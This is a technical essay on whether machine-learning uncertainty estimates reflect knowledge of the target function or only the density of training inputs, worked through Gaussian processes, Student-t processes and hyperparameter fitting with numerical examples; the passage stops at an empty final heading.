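# Whether learned models' uncertainty estimates reflect the target function or only where the samples lie

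## What is a model's uncertainty estimate supposed to report?

An uncertainty estimate is a number that a machine-learning model attaches to a prediction to indicate how far off the prediction may be. A forecasting model may give tomorrow's temperature with a margin of two degrees, and an image classifier may give a label with a probability of 83%. People use these numbers to make decisions. A hospital may send a scan to a radiologist when the classifier's probability is low, and a chemist may choose the next experiment where the margin is widest. Both assume that the number reflects what the data have established about the quantity being predicted. It might instead reflect only how close the new input is to the training inputs. The two are often correlated, so people treat them as the same, but in some very simple cases they are unrelated.

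The usual setting is supervised learning. Someone collects pairs of training inputs and observed target values, and assumes that an unknown relation, the target function, connects them. A learning algorithm picks, from a large set of candidate functions, one that fits the pairs, and then applies it to new inputs. When the target values are numbers, the task is called regression.

For example, someone wants to know how long her kettle takes to boil different amounts of water, so she times ten fillings of between half a litre and one litre. The volumes are the training inputs, the stopwatch readings are the target values, and the target function is the average boiling time at each volume. Two fillings of 0.7 litres give slightly different readings because the tap water is colder some mornings and she is sometimes slow to press the button. She has no reading for 1.5 litres.

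### Scatter and ignorance

The scatter at 0.7 litres is aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if she knew the target function. Her doubt about the average time at 1.5 litres is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing that function. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, likewise states that someone who knew the exact distribution of outcomes for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty there, even if several outcomes were still possible.

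*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might be equally unsure of both answers, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word. The paper also shows why a single probability cannot represent both kinds of uncertainty. If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely, the chance of heads averaged over the biases is one half, the same as for a coin known to be fair. A model that outputs only this average gives the same number for complete ignorance of the bias as for the most anyone can know about a toss. The difference is visible only in the spread of the candidate biases before averaging.

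The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. If the kettle owner also records the temperature of the tap water, part of what looked like random scatter becomes a predictable effect of a second input. But she now has to learn a function of two variables from the same ten readings, so her epistemic uncertainty goes up. This dependence on the set-up is one reason researchers dispute whether "epistemic" should simply mean "reducible". They also measure epistemic uncertainty in different ways. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found density-based, information-based and variance-based quantities all called by that name. The sense used above, doubt about which function is true, is narrower than most of these and easier to test.

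### When the remaining functions agree

The simplest way to measure doubt about the true function is version space learning, an idealised procedure that Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe. It assumes that the observations contain no noise and that the true function is among the candidates. Each training pair then eliminates every candidate that contradicts it. To predict at a new input, one evaluates all the surviving functions there. The range of their values is the epistemic uncertainty, and the prediction is certain if they all give the same value. Bayesian methods work similarly, but instead of eliminating functions, they give each one a probability, which the data raise or lower. The uncertainty is then the spread of the functions' values, weighted by those probabilities.

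One of their examples shows how much uncertainty depends on the choice of candidate functions. The task is to classify points on a plane, where the positive points are those inside an unknown rectangle. If the rectangle's sides must be parallel to the axes, the observations imply that one of three new points is positive and another is negative, so only the third is uncertain. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, all three points become uncertain, even though the observations are the same.

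Epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data. Tighter assumptions leave fewer functions consistent with the data, which reduces the uncertainty. This is appropriate if the assumptions are true, but if they are false, all the remaining functions may agree on a wrong answer. Misspecification is a mismatch between a model's assumptions and the true target function or noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that doubt about the set of candidate functions itself is very hard to quantify, and most work leaves it out. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021), for instance, explicitly sets misspecification aside and measures the remaining disagreement between functions. It warns that this disagreement depends strongly on the prior, the probabilities assigned to functions before any data arrive.

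### Novelty scores

A novelty score measures how unlike the training inputs a new input is, without using the target values. The simplest version is the distance to the nearest training input. Others estimate the input density, which is how closely the training inputs are packed around a point, and flag the sparse regions. *A review of novelty detection* defines the task as identifying test data that differ in some respect from the data available in training. It gives critical systems as a typical application, since they produce many normal records and few abnormal ones. The score is sensible for that purpose because a sensor reading unlike any earlier one is worth checking, whatever it turns out to mean.

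But whether there have been inputs like this one is a different question from whether the functions that are still possible agree on this input. Two pictures show how different the answers can be.

In the first case, the kettle owner knows that boiling time is a linear function of the volume of water. Two exact readings determine the line, so from readings at half a litre and one litre she can calculate the time for 1.5 litres or for fifteen. The novelty score rises as the volume moves further from her readings, while the epistemic uncertainty stays at zero. If her stopwatch is noisy, the slope is slightly uncertain and the error grows with distance, but she can shrink it by taking more readings between half a litre and one litre, without measuring any larger volume.

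The second example is an alphabetical telephone directory, where the input is a person's position in the list and the target is the last digit of their number. If someone reads every second entry, thousands in all, each unread entry lies directly between two read ones, so a distance-based score rates it as very familiar. But the neighbours' digits don't help predict the unread one, and all ten digits remain possible. This uncertainty is epistemic because reading the entry would remove it.

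People merge the two partly because doing so works in the middle ground. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that when the candidate set is rich enough to produce almost any boundary between classes, a method can only learn locally, and its epistemic uncertainty is high wherever there are no examples. Low input density is then a proxy for high epistemic uncertainty, provided that neighbouring inputs also have similar target values. That assumption does not hold for the directory.

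Some authors treat the proxy as the definition. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) relates epistemic uncertainty directly to input density and describes it as "an unsupervised quantity", meaning that it does not involve target values. Taken literally, this makes the straight line at fifteen litres uncertain by definition, which seems a poor description of someone who can work out the answer. Researchers also use the proxy to evaluate their methods. According to *probly* (2026), the most common stand-in for the quality of epistemic uncertainty is the detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those drawn from a different distribution than the training inputs. The test mixes OOD inputs with in-distribution ones and scores how well the estimate separates them. A pure distance measure could do well on such a test without any information about the target function. *Out-of-Distribution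 Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises the related objection that with enough training data a model's epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero, even though there are as many OOD inputs as before.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy experiment to compare distance from the training data with whether the data determine the answer. The target function was sin(*x*² + *y*²), which repeats at a fixed interval in *u* = *x*² + *y*². The 1,200 training points came from a wedge between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and the test points lay between 2.2 and 4 units out. For someone who knows that the function repeats, the training data determine the answer at 56.3% of the test points, because their *u* is one or two periods above a value in the training range. These answerable points were farther from the training data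 on average than the rest, with a mean nearest-neighbour distance of 1.16 against 0.82. A distance score therefore tended to rate them as more uncertain than the rest, and so did the disagreement within a deep ensemble, which is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starts.

A single function, chosen for its repeating bands, cannot show how common such reversals are. The search program recovered the formula partly because its fixed list of operations included the sine. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine from the list, the program returned a wrong formula. The values at the distant points can be worked out from the data and an assumption about what kinds of function to consider, as in the kettle example.

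### The Gaussian process

Separating these influences exactly requires a model whose assumptions are all written down and whose uncertainty can be calculated from them. The standard choice is the Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. Before any data are observed, it assigns probabilities to whole curves. Observations then shift probability towards curves that pass through or near the observed points, and the spread of the reweighted curves at an input is the uncertainty there. Formally, the function values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. For example, the average boiling times for ten volumes of water have a ten-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

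A bell curve in ten dimensions needs a covariance for each pair of values, and the kernel supplies it. The kernel is a function that takes two inputs and states how strongly the values there are assumed to vary together. The most familiar is the squared exponential, also called the RBF kernel:

$$k(x,x') = a^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The kernel's adjustable settings and the noise variance are the hyperparameters. The amplitude *a* sets how far the function's values typically range. The lengthscale ℓ is the distance over which values stay strongly correlated. The values at two inputs one lengthscale apart have a correlation of about 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two lengthscales and 0.01 at three. The noise variance σ² sets how much observations scatter around the function. Hüllermeier and Waegeman identify the noise variance with aleatoric uncertainty and suggest treating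 the rest of the predicted variance as epistemic. They add that the kernel's settings largely determine the epistemic part.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction to Gaussian Processes*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through an example with one noise-free observation and an amplitude of 1. The observed value is 1.2, and the kernel gives a correlation of 0.9 between the observed point and the one to predict. The prediction is 1.08, with a band of one standard deviation on either side, from 0.64 to 1.52. The width of the band comes from the posterior variance, which has a closed formula. With a correlation of 0.95, the prediction rises to 1.14 and the band narrows to 0.83 to 1.45.

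Under the squared exponential kernel, a correlation of 0.9 means that the new input and the observed one lie about 0.46 lengthscales apart, and 0.95 means about 0.32. Moving the new input closer to the observation could raise the correlation from 0.9 to 0.95, but so could leaving both inputs where they are and assuming a lengthscale about 43% longer. The uncertainty band narrows by the same amount either way, although the new input is closer to the data only in the first case.

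The lengthscale also determines where the model falls between the two cases above. Dive into Deep Learning tries several lengthscales on inputs that span 25 units. At a lengthscale of 0.1, the function's values at inputs 5 and 10 are essentially uncorrelated, and the uncertainty band widens almost as soon as it leaves a data point, much as in the directory example. At a lengthscale of 10, these values are highly correlated, and each observation informs predictions over a wide range of inputs. No finite lengthscale reproduces the straight-line kettle example, however, because the squared exponential correlation fades to zero with distance. Someone who knows that the function is a line therefore has to choose a different kernel.

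The resulting bands are good if they are calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches observed frequency. For example, 95% intervals should contain the truth 95% of the time. The share of intervals that contain the truth is their coverage. A statistician can average coverage over all inputs (marginal coverage) or require the stated coverage at practically every input (conditional coverage). Marginal coverage is easier to achieve, and a model can achieve it with intervals that are too wide near the data and far too narrow elsewhere.

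### Changing one thing at a time

An uncertainty estimate can depend on the training inputs, the observed target values and the model's assumptions. We can test whether a given model's estimate depends on one of these by changing it, holding the other two fixed, and checking whether the estimate changes.

In the kettle example, we can check the effect of the inputs by keeping the ten stopwatch readings but pairing them with other volumes. To check the effect of the target values, we can keep the volumes and replace the readings with implausible ones that jump between one and nine minutes. If the estimate stays the same after this replacement, it did not depend on the readings. To check the effect of the assumptions, we can keep every pair and replace the straight line with a flexible curve, or one lengthscale with another. A nearest-neighbour novelty score responds to the first change and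 by construction ignores the second. In the rectangle example, all three changes can matter, since relabelling one point alters which rectangles fit the data.

Software often fits the hyperparameters to the data. New target values then change the model's assumptions, and the estimate may change for that reason alone. The check on target values therefore needs two runs, one with the hyperparameters frozen and one with them refitted. An estimate that stays the same when the target values change can still be correct. With two exact readings and a straight-line model, for example, the epistemic uncertainty at 1.5 litres is zero whatever the stopwatch showed, and zero is correct as long as boiling time really is a straight line in volume.

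## Does a Gaussian process's error bar depend on the values it was trained on?

If the hyperparameters are fixed and the noise is Gaussian, a Gaussian process's error bar does not depend on the target values it was trained on. The training inputs and the kernel determine the bar's width at every point, and the target values affect only the prediction at its centre.

### The mean and the variance

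Suppose there are *n* training inputs, with their target values in a list *y*, and a new input *x*\*. The kernel supplies the matrix *K*, which holds the covariances between the function's values at the training inputs, and the list *k*\*, which holds their covariances with the value at *x*\*. It also supplies *k*(*x*\*, *x*\*), the variance at *x*\* before any data arrive. The noise variance is σ², *I* is the identity matrix, and the function's average before any data is zero. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the *Regression* chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, give the posterior mean and variance as

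$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y$$

$$\mathrm{var}(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the target values. A target value gets a large weight if the kernel assigns it a strong correlation with the value at *x*\*. The inverse matrix makes two values measured at almost the same place split one weight between them, and it reduces the weights when the noise is large.

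The variance at *x*\* is the prior variance minus the part that the observations account for. That part is larger when the training inputs correlate strongly with *x*\*, and smaller when they duplicate one another or the noise is high. The target values *y* appear in the formula for the mean but not the variance. Predicting a new noisy reading instead of the function itself requires adding σ² to the variance, which introduces no target values either.

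The reason is that jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent. The weights are chosen so that the difference between the function's unknown value at *x*\* and the weighted sum of readings has zero covariance with every reading. The readings therefore carry no information about this difference, not even about its likely size. Once the readings are known, the weighted sum is a fixed number, so the remaining uncertainty is the variance of the difference, which is the same as it was before anyone took a reading.

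In the earlier example with one noise-free reading of 1.2, a reading of −5 instead would have moved the prediction from 1.08 to −4.5. The band would have kept the same width, even though −5 is five standard deviations from the prior mean.

### A worked example with two points

The effect is easier to judge with two readings, since they can disagree with each other. Suppose someone observes a function without noise at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and wants its value at 0.5. The kernel is the squared exponential, with lengthscale 1 and amplitude 1. The two observed values have a correlation of 0.607 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.882 with the value at 0.5. The formula for the mean gives each reading a weight of 0.882/1.607 = 0.549, and the variance is

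$$1 - \frac{2 \times 0.882^2}{1 + 0.607} \approx 0.030$$

which is a standard deviation of about 0.17.

If both readings are 0, the prediction at 0.5 is 0, with a 95% band from −0.34 to 0.34. If the readings are −3 and 3, the prediction and band at 0.5 are the same. The band is reasonable in the first case, but in the second the function climbs six units over a distance of one, and the readings don't show whether it climbs evenly or jumps near one end. If most of the climb happens before 0.5, the true value there could be 2.

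Under this kernel, the difference between the two values has a standard deviation of 0.89, so a climb of 6, almost seven standard deviations, is extremely unlikely. A person would take this as evidence that the function is rougher or larger in scale than the kernel implies. The posterior variance cannot reflect that evidence, because its calculation treats the lengthscale and amplitude as known.

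Even a surprising observation narrows the band. After the reading of −3 at *x* = 0, the model predicts −1.8 at *x* = 1, with a standard deviation of 0.80. The reading there is 3, six standard deviations from the prediction. It reduces the standard deviation at *x* = 0.5 from 0.47 to 0.17, just as a reading of −1.8 would have.

This is still the correct calculation for someone who is certain of the kernel, because surprising values wouldn't change that person's beliefs about how rough the function is. But few users are that certain, and refitting the hyperparameters lets the values affect the error bar's width indirectly.

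### How closely the error bar follows the input density

The variance depends on the training data only through the inputs, so it might measure input density. Williams, Qazaz and colleagues worked out how far it does in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (1995). They studied generalised linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, such as a row of bumps along the input axis, and only the weights are unknown. Rasmussen and Williams explain that a GP with a squared exponential kernel is the same kind of model with infinitely many basis functions.

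In this model, the error bar has two parts, the noise variance and the variance due to uncertainty about the weights. Williams and colleagues note that the weight part is independent of the targets if the noise variance is given. They then asked what one data point does to it. Let *r* be the ratio of the prior variance to the noise variance at that point. After one observation there, the weight part is

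$$\sigma^2\,\frac{r}{1+r}$$

This is always less than σ², so the total variance at a data point is less than 2σ², however large the prior variance was. The prior covariance determines how far the dip extends, and further data can only deepen it. If the kettle owner's readings scatter by six seconds, a single reading at 1.5 litres brings her margin there below 8.5 seconds, whatever time the stopwatch showed.

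To see the effect of many points, Williams and colleagues first took basis functions that do not overlap, so that each covers one bin of the input space. Suppose a bin has volume *v*, its basis function has height *h*, and *n* of the *N* training inputs fall inside it. With a prior precision α on the weights (the inverse of their prior variance), the weight part of the variance inside the bin is

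$$\frac{h^2}{\alpha + n h^2/\sigma^2}$$

As α goes to zero, the prior stops mattering and this becomes σ²/*n*. A histogram estimates the input density in the bin as *p*(*x*) = *n*/(*Nv*), so the same quantity equals

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N\,p(x)\,v}$$

The variance is therefore inversely proportional to the input density. This is the rule that the average of *n* readings has a variance of σ²/*n*. The estimate for each bin depends only on the readings in that bin.

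Overlapping basis functions give approximately the same result. The prediction at *x* is then a weighted average of targets from a region around *x*, and the size of that region replaces the bin's volume. The approximation holds only if the region is small compared with the distances over which the density changes.

Williams and colleagues compared the variance with the density of the inputs in one dimension, drawing the inputs from a mixture of two bell curves. They trained three models on 1,000 points each. Each model used a constant and 16 basis functions of one kind (Gaussian bumps, sigmoid curves or polynomials). For all three, the inverse of the variance plotted against *x* closely resembled the input density. For the Gaussian bumps, the logarithm of the inverse density plotted against the logarithm of the variance lay close to a straight line of slope 1, especially where data were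 plentiful.

The result applies only narrowly, as the paper notes. In sparse regions, the approximation breaks down because predictions draw on targets from far away, including from the dense regions. In dense regions it holds, but uncertainty about the weights adds little to the total there. For example, with six seconds of scatter, increasing the readings in a bin from nine to 36 halves the uncertainty about the average but reduces the total standard deviation for the next reading only from 6.3 seconds to 6.1.

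Error bars also depend on the model's flexibility. Williams and colleagues showed that the variance due to uncertainty in the weights, averaged over the training inputs, equals σ² times the effective number of parameters divided by *N*. For the same inputs, a model with more effective parameters therefore gives wider error bars on average.

Another weakness is the assumption that noise is the same everywhere. If most of the data lie in one region, that region dominates the estimate of the noise variance. An isolated point elsewhere then pulls the error bar down to nearly the same level, even though a single reading is poor evidence of how much readings scatter there. Williams and colleagues say in a footnote that a wrong model adds a third component to the error, which they leave out of their analysis.

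### Distance depends on the kernel

The training inputs affect a GP's variance only through the covariances the kernel assigns. These need not follow ordinary distance, so the error bar is not simply a novelty score.

Bayesian linear regression with two inputs models the function as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with an independent standard normal prior on each weight. This is a GP whose kernel is the dot product of two input vectors. Suppose all the training inputs have the form (*t*, *t*), with ten values of *t* from 0.1 to 1.0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. On this diagonal the function equals *t*(*w*₁ + *w*₂), so the data determine the sum of the weights almost exactly but contain no information about their difference.

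At (10, 10) the function equals ten times the sum. The model is nearly certain of it, although the nearest training input is 12.7 units away. At (0.5, −0.5) the function equals half the difference. This point is only 0.72 units from a training input, but it keeps its full prior variance, and no amount of further data on the diagonal would reduce it. A squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 and amplitude 1 reverses the order, with the same inputs and the same targets:

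| Query | Distance to nearest training input | Standard deviation before and after the data, linear kernel | Standard deviation before and after the data, squared exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 12.7 | 14.1 → 0.05 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.72 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 1.00 → 0.63 |

Park and Blei (2024) take linear regression as evidence for the opposite view. In *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, they argue that a model's uncertainty should be high for inputs that are improbable in the training data and low for probable ones. They show that the predictive variance of Bayesian linear regression is a constant plus a multiple of an "energy", which is, up to a constant, the negative log density of a Gaussian fitted to the training inputs. From this they derive the criterion that a neural network's variance should be proportional to such an energy.

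The identity is correct, and it also holds on the diagonal, where the fitted Gaussian is a long, extremely thin ellipse. Under this Gaussian, (0.5, −0.5) is far more improbable than (10, 10). But (10, 10) is still about 16 standard deviations from the centre, so any sensible novelty detector would flag it, even though the model predicts the function there to within about 0.05. The energy ranks the two points correctly, but whether an input is improbable in the training data is a poor guide to the size of its error bar.

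The fitted Gaussian can also be a bad description of where the inputs lie. If half the training inputs are near −1 and half near 1, a single Gaussian fitted to them peaks in the empty gap between them, and linear regression's uncertainty is lowest there. Park and Blei criticise other methods for reporting too little uncertainty in such a gap, but linear regression's low uncertainty there is justified if the function really is a line.

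More precisely, the variance depends on a density that the kernel defines. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2023) constructs such a density to guarantee a controller's accuracy. For each query, it counts the training inputs that are informative about the query according to the kernel, and uses the count to derive an upper bound on the posterior standard deviation. For the squared exponential kernel, the informative inputs lie inside a ball around the query. For a linear kernel, the region looks more like a segment of a sphere, containing inputs in nearly the same direction from the origin as the query and at least as far out.

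The limit guarantees a small error bar where the density is high, but the error bar can also be small where the density is low. At (10, 10), for example, no training input is as far out as the query, so the limit is useless even though the exact variance is tiny.

*Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (Butler, Feng and colleagues, 2025) turns the posterior variance into a score between 0 and 1, the fraction of the prior variance that the data have removed. In the diagonal example, the score is above 0.9999 at (10, 10) and exactly 0 at (0.5, −0.5). Butler and colleagues note that simple kernels such as the squared exponential make the score depend directly on distance from the data, while periodic and linear kernels can give more surprising patterns.

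They applied it to the average electricity consumption of 370 households in a Portuguese city, using a kernel that combines a repeating cycle with a slow decay. After training on the first 1,000 samples, the model made useful forecasts for a few days beyond the data, and the score fell as the forecasts moved further ahead. With such a kernel, the same hour on the next day can be more closely related to the data than an hour nearer in time.

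The name "knowledge score" overstates what this quantity measures, however. In the two-point example, it is 0.97 at *x* = 0.5 whether the readings are 0 and 0 or −3 and 3. It measures how much we would learn from readings at those inputs if the model's assumptions were correct, and checking those assumptions is a separate task.

### Planning measurements in advance

A natural strategy for choosing what to measure is to measure wherever the model is least certain, update the model, and repeat. With fixed hyperparameters, the readings never affect these choices, because a Gaussian process's variance depends only on where the measurements were taken. If a fixed rule breaks ties, the experimenter can compute the whole list of locations before taking the first reading.

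In the two-point example, if only inputs between 0 and 1 are allowed, the next measurement is at 0.5 whether the readings were 0 and 0 or −3 and 3. The readings also don't affect any other plan that depends only on the posterior covariance, such as one that minimises the average variance over a region.

This can be convenient, because a team with fifty sensors can install them all at once and lose nothing by not waiting for results. But suppose the team is mapping the temperature of a lake that is nearly uniform except for a sharp drop at one depth. A plan based on variance spreads the measurements according to the kernel, placing them no more densely around the drop than in the uniform water. Someone who looked at the readings would concentrate later measurements around the drop after the first few.

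Strategies that also use the posterior mean do respond to the readings. *Upgrading from Gaussian Processes to Student's-T Processes* (Tracey and Wolpert, 2018) describes expected improvement, the most common such strategy for finding a function's minimum. It chooses the input where a new value would, on average, improve most on the lowest value so far. That average depends on the posterior mean as well as the standard deviation, so low readings lead to more measurements nearby. The readings affect the choice only through the mean and the lowest value so far.

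### Student-t processes

Some researchers consider it a defect that a GP's error bars don't depend on the training targets, and have changed the model so that they do. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014) call this independence "a somewhat disappointing feature" of GPs in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*. They replace the Gaussian distribution over function values with a multivariate Student-t distribution, which gives more probability to extreme values. An additional parameter, ν > 2, controls how heavy the tails are, and the process approaches a GP as ν grows.

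With the same kernel and hyperparameters, the posterior mean is the same as for a GP. The variance is the GP variance multiplied by

$$\frac{\nu + \beta - 2}{\nu + n - 2}, \qquad \beta = y^\top K^{-1} y$$

The number β measures how surprising the targets are under the kernel. If the data follow the model, β equals *n* on average and the factor is close to 1. Targets that vary more than expected raise β and widen the band, and targets that vary less narrow it. β depends on both the size of the targets and the differences between neighbouring values. In the two-point example, where the expected β is 2, readings of 3 and 3 give a β of 11.2, while readings of −3 and 3 give 45.7.

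With ν = 5, a Student-t process gives a standard deviation at *x* = 0.5 of 0.14 for the readings 0 and 0, and 0.54 for −3 and 3. A GP gives 0.17 for both. The Student-t process's standard deviation therefore grows when the data conflict with the model's assumptions, and this requires almost no extra computation.

The Student-t process's error bar does not depend on where the conflict is, because β is a single number for the whole data set and scales the variance by the same factor everywhere. Suppose we add a second pair of readings far from the first, so that the readings at 0 and 1 are both 0 and those at 100 and 101 are −3 and 3. In the middle of each pair, a GP gives a standard deviation of 0.17, and the Student-t process with ν = 5 gives 0.46. The steep climb near 100 has widened the band around the flat stretch near 0 as much as the band around the climb.

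Shah and colleagues explain this by proving that the same process results from taking a GP and treating a single factor that scales the whole kernel as unknown, with an inverse gamma prior. The multiplier above is the posterior mean of that factor. The targets therefore inform only the estimate of one overall scale, the squared amplitude, and don't affect the lengthscale or how the uncertainty varies from place to place. In terms of the earlier argument, the remainder at a new input is still uncorrelated with the readings but no longer independent of them, since large readings make a large remainder more likely.

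The common factor also leaves the order of the variances unchanged. If a GP has its highest variance at some input, a Student-t process with the same hyperparameters has its highest variance there too. An experimenter who always measures the most uncertain point will therefore measure the same points in the same order with either process. The readings can affect when the experimenter stops, but not where they measure next.

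Tracey and Wolpert recommend Student-t processes for aircraft design, where near-discontinuities such as the onset of a stall interrupt otherwise smooth behaviour. A Gaussian prior gives such jumps extremely low probability, so a heavier-tailed prior is sensible. But it also raises the uncertainty throughout the design space, including smooth regions far from the stall.

The experiments by Shah and colleagues favor the Student-t process, but they do not isolate the effect of the rescaling. The Student-t process assigned higher probability to the test data than a GP did on all five regression data sets, and its mean squared error was lower on three. In a search for the minimum of a one-dimensional test function, it came within 0.1% of the answer after 8.1 steps on average, against 10.7 for a GP. However, fitting to the targets also gave the two models different hyperparameters, so some of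 the advantage may come from the fitting.

### Non-Gaussian noise

The targets can also affect the error bar through the noise model, or likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation for a given value of the function. The Cambridge University Press textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* gives exact inference for noise-free observations and additive Gaussian noise, and treats other observation models separately. For counts, yes/no labels or readings with frequent outliers, the posterior is not Gaussian, and users generally have to approximate it.

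A standard method, Laplace's approximation, finds the most probable function values and fits a Gaussian around them. The variance then has the same form as before, except that the common σ² is replaced by a separate effective noise variance for each observation, equal to the inverse of the curvature of the log-likelihood at the fitted value. With Gaussian noise, the curvature is the same for every observation, so the variance does not depend on the targets. With most other likelihoods, the curvature depends on the fitted function, which depends on the targets.

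Suppose an ecologist counts frogs at sites along a river and models the counts as Poisson, with the logarithm of the expected count given by a GP with mean 0 and amplitude 1. At an isolated site with a count of 0, the approximation gives an effective noise variance of 1.76 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.80. With a count of 5, the effective noise variance is 0.27 and the standard deviation is 0.46, because high counts determine the logarithm of the expected count more precisely than low ones. The difference shrinks with distance from the site. Half a lengthscale away, the standard deviations are 0.85 and 0.62, and several lengthscales away both return to 1.

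A plan that always measures the most uncertain point can therefore become adaptive. Suppose the ecologist has visited two isolated sites and has time to revisit only one. If the counts were 0 and 5, the plan sends her back to the site with the 0, which she could not have predicted before counting.

The likelihood changes only how much each observation counts. The kernel still determines how far an observation's influence extends, and it does so in the same way along the whole river. With heavy-tailed noise, for example, a reading that disagrees strongly with its neighbours has almost no weight, so the band near it widens roughly as if nobody had taken the reading. This is useful when the reading is a mistake. Where the function itself is jagged, the band also widens, but the model treats the jumps as bad readings, and its mean passes smoothly between them.

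## How do hyperparameters set a model's confidence away from the data?

With Gaussian noise, the target values can change a Gaussian process's error bars only through the hyperparameters. Most software fits the lengthscale, amplitude and noise variance to the targets, then calculates the posterior variance as if the fitted values were exact. These few values apply to the whole function, so the targets influence the error bars only crudely.

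### The marginal likelihood

The usual criterion for the fit is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed targets under the model, averaged over all the functions in the prior. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the hyperparameters that make it largest. In the notation used above, its logarithm is

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(K+\sigma^2 I) \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

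The data-fit term, which contains *y*, is low when the targets would be surprising under the kernel. The complexity term, which contains the determinant, does not involve the targets and is low when the model spreads its probability over many different lists of targets. A short lengthscale makes almost any list possible but gives each one little probability. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the resulting optimum as the kernel that is just expressive enough to fit the data.

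The two-point example has noiseless readings at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and an amplitude of 1. The table gives the log marginal likelihood at three lengthscales for a steep pair of readings and a flat pair, and the standard deviations at one point between the readings and one point beyond them.

| Lengthscale | Log likelihood, readings −3 and 3 | Log likelihood, readings 1 and 1 | Standard deviation at *x* = 0.5 | Standard deviation at *x* = 3 |
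|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −10.9 | −2.83 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −24.5 | −2.23 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 10 | −1,804 | −0.03 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

For the steep pair, shortening the lengthscale from 1 to 0.3 makes the readings about 800,000 times more probable. The standard deviation at 0.5 rises from 0.17 to 0.94, so the model is no longer confident about the value halfway up the climb. Shortening the lengthscale further raises the likelihood only slightly. At a lengthscale of 0.3, each reading is still three standard deviations from the prior mean, so software that also fits the amplitude raises it to 3.0, which increases the standard deviation at 0.5 to 2.8.

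For the flat pair, the likelihood rises with the lengthscale, and the error bars shrink both between the readings and beyond them.

### One lengthscale for the whole function

The model uses a single lengthscale for every part of the function. In the earlier example, the flat pair has value 0 at inputs 0 and 1, and the steep pair has values −3 and 3 at inputs 100 and 101. With the amplitude at 1, the steep pair pulls the fitted lengthscale below 0.3. This raises the standard deviation in the middle of the flat pair from 0.17 to more than 0.94, although the flat pair has not changed.

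With up to 59 flat pairs, all far apart, the steep pair still determines the fit, and the best lengthscale stays close to zero. With 60, the best lengthscale jumps to about 1, and the standard deviation in the middle of the steep climb drops back to about 0.17. The flat readings elsewhere now outweigh the steep ones, so the model is far too confident in the one place where the function changes quickly. The lake with a sharp temperature drop at one depth is a realistic example.

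The jump between 59 and 60 pairs occurs because the likelihood has two peaks of nearly equal height. *Bayesian Bridge Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) warns that a single point estimate is a misleading summary of such a likelihood.

### Flat data and infinite lengthscales

If a model has only two readings, both equal to 1, no finite lengthscale fits them best. Once the lengthscale is long, each tenfold increase makes the readings about ten times more probable, without limit. As the lengthscale goes to infinity, the model's prediction approaches 1 at every input and its error bar approaches zero.

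Nearly equal readings give nearly the same result as equal ones. If they differ by a small amount *d*, the best lengthscale is about 1/*d*. Readings of 1 and 1.1 give a lengthscale of about 10 and a standard deviation of 0.04 at *x* = 3. Readings of 1 and 1.01 give a lengthscale of about 100 and a standard deviation there about a hundred times smaller.

Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, proved that this is a general problem when readings are noise-free and the lengthscale is fitted by maximum likelihood. Ill-posed means that small changes in the data can cause large changes in the predictions. If all the readings differ from the prior mean by the same constant, the fitted lengthscale is infinite and the posterior variance is zero everywhere. The proof covers the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the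 squared exponential, and extends to the squared exponential when there is one input.

The lengthscale is still infinite if the user also fits the amplitude or a parametric prior mean. Replacing maximum likelihood with leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores how well the model predicts each reading from the others, does not fix this either.

If the model assumes some noise, the variance stays above zero, but the lengthscale can still go to infinity. Karvonen and Oates found this numerically with three readings when the assumed noise was large enough, even when the readings differed. With an infinite lengthscale, the model treats the function as an unknown constant. Two readings with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 then give a standard deviation of 0.07 at every input, however far it is from the readings.

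A prior that makes very long lengthscales improbable enough also keeps the estimated lengthscale finite. Karvonen and Oates consider this rather arbitrary, since the choice of prior then determines the estimate.

They list several situations where data can be constant. For example, two computer models of the same process may differ by a constant, or a search for a function's minimum may begin on a plateau. They recommend that software check for constant readings and either warn the user or stop.

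### Fitting only the amplitude

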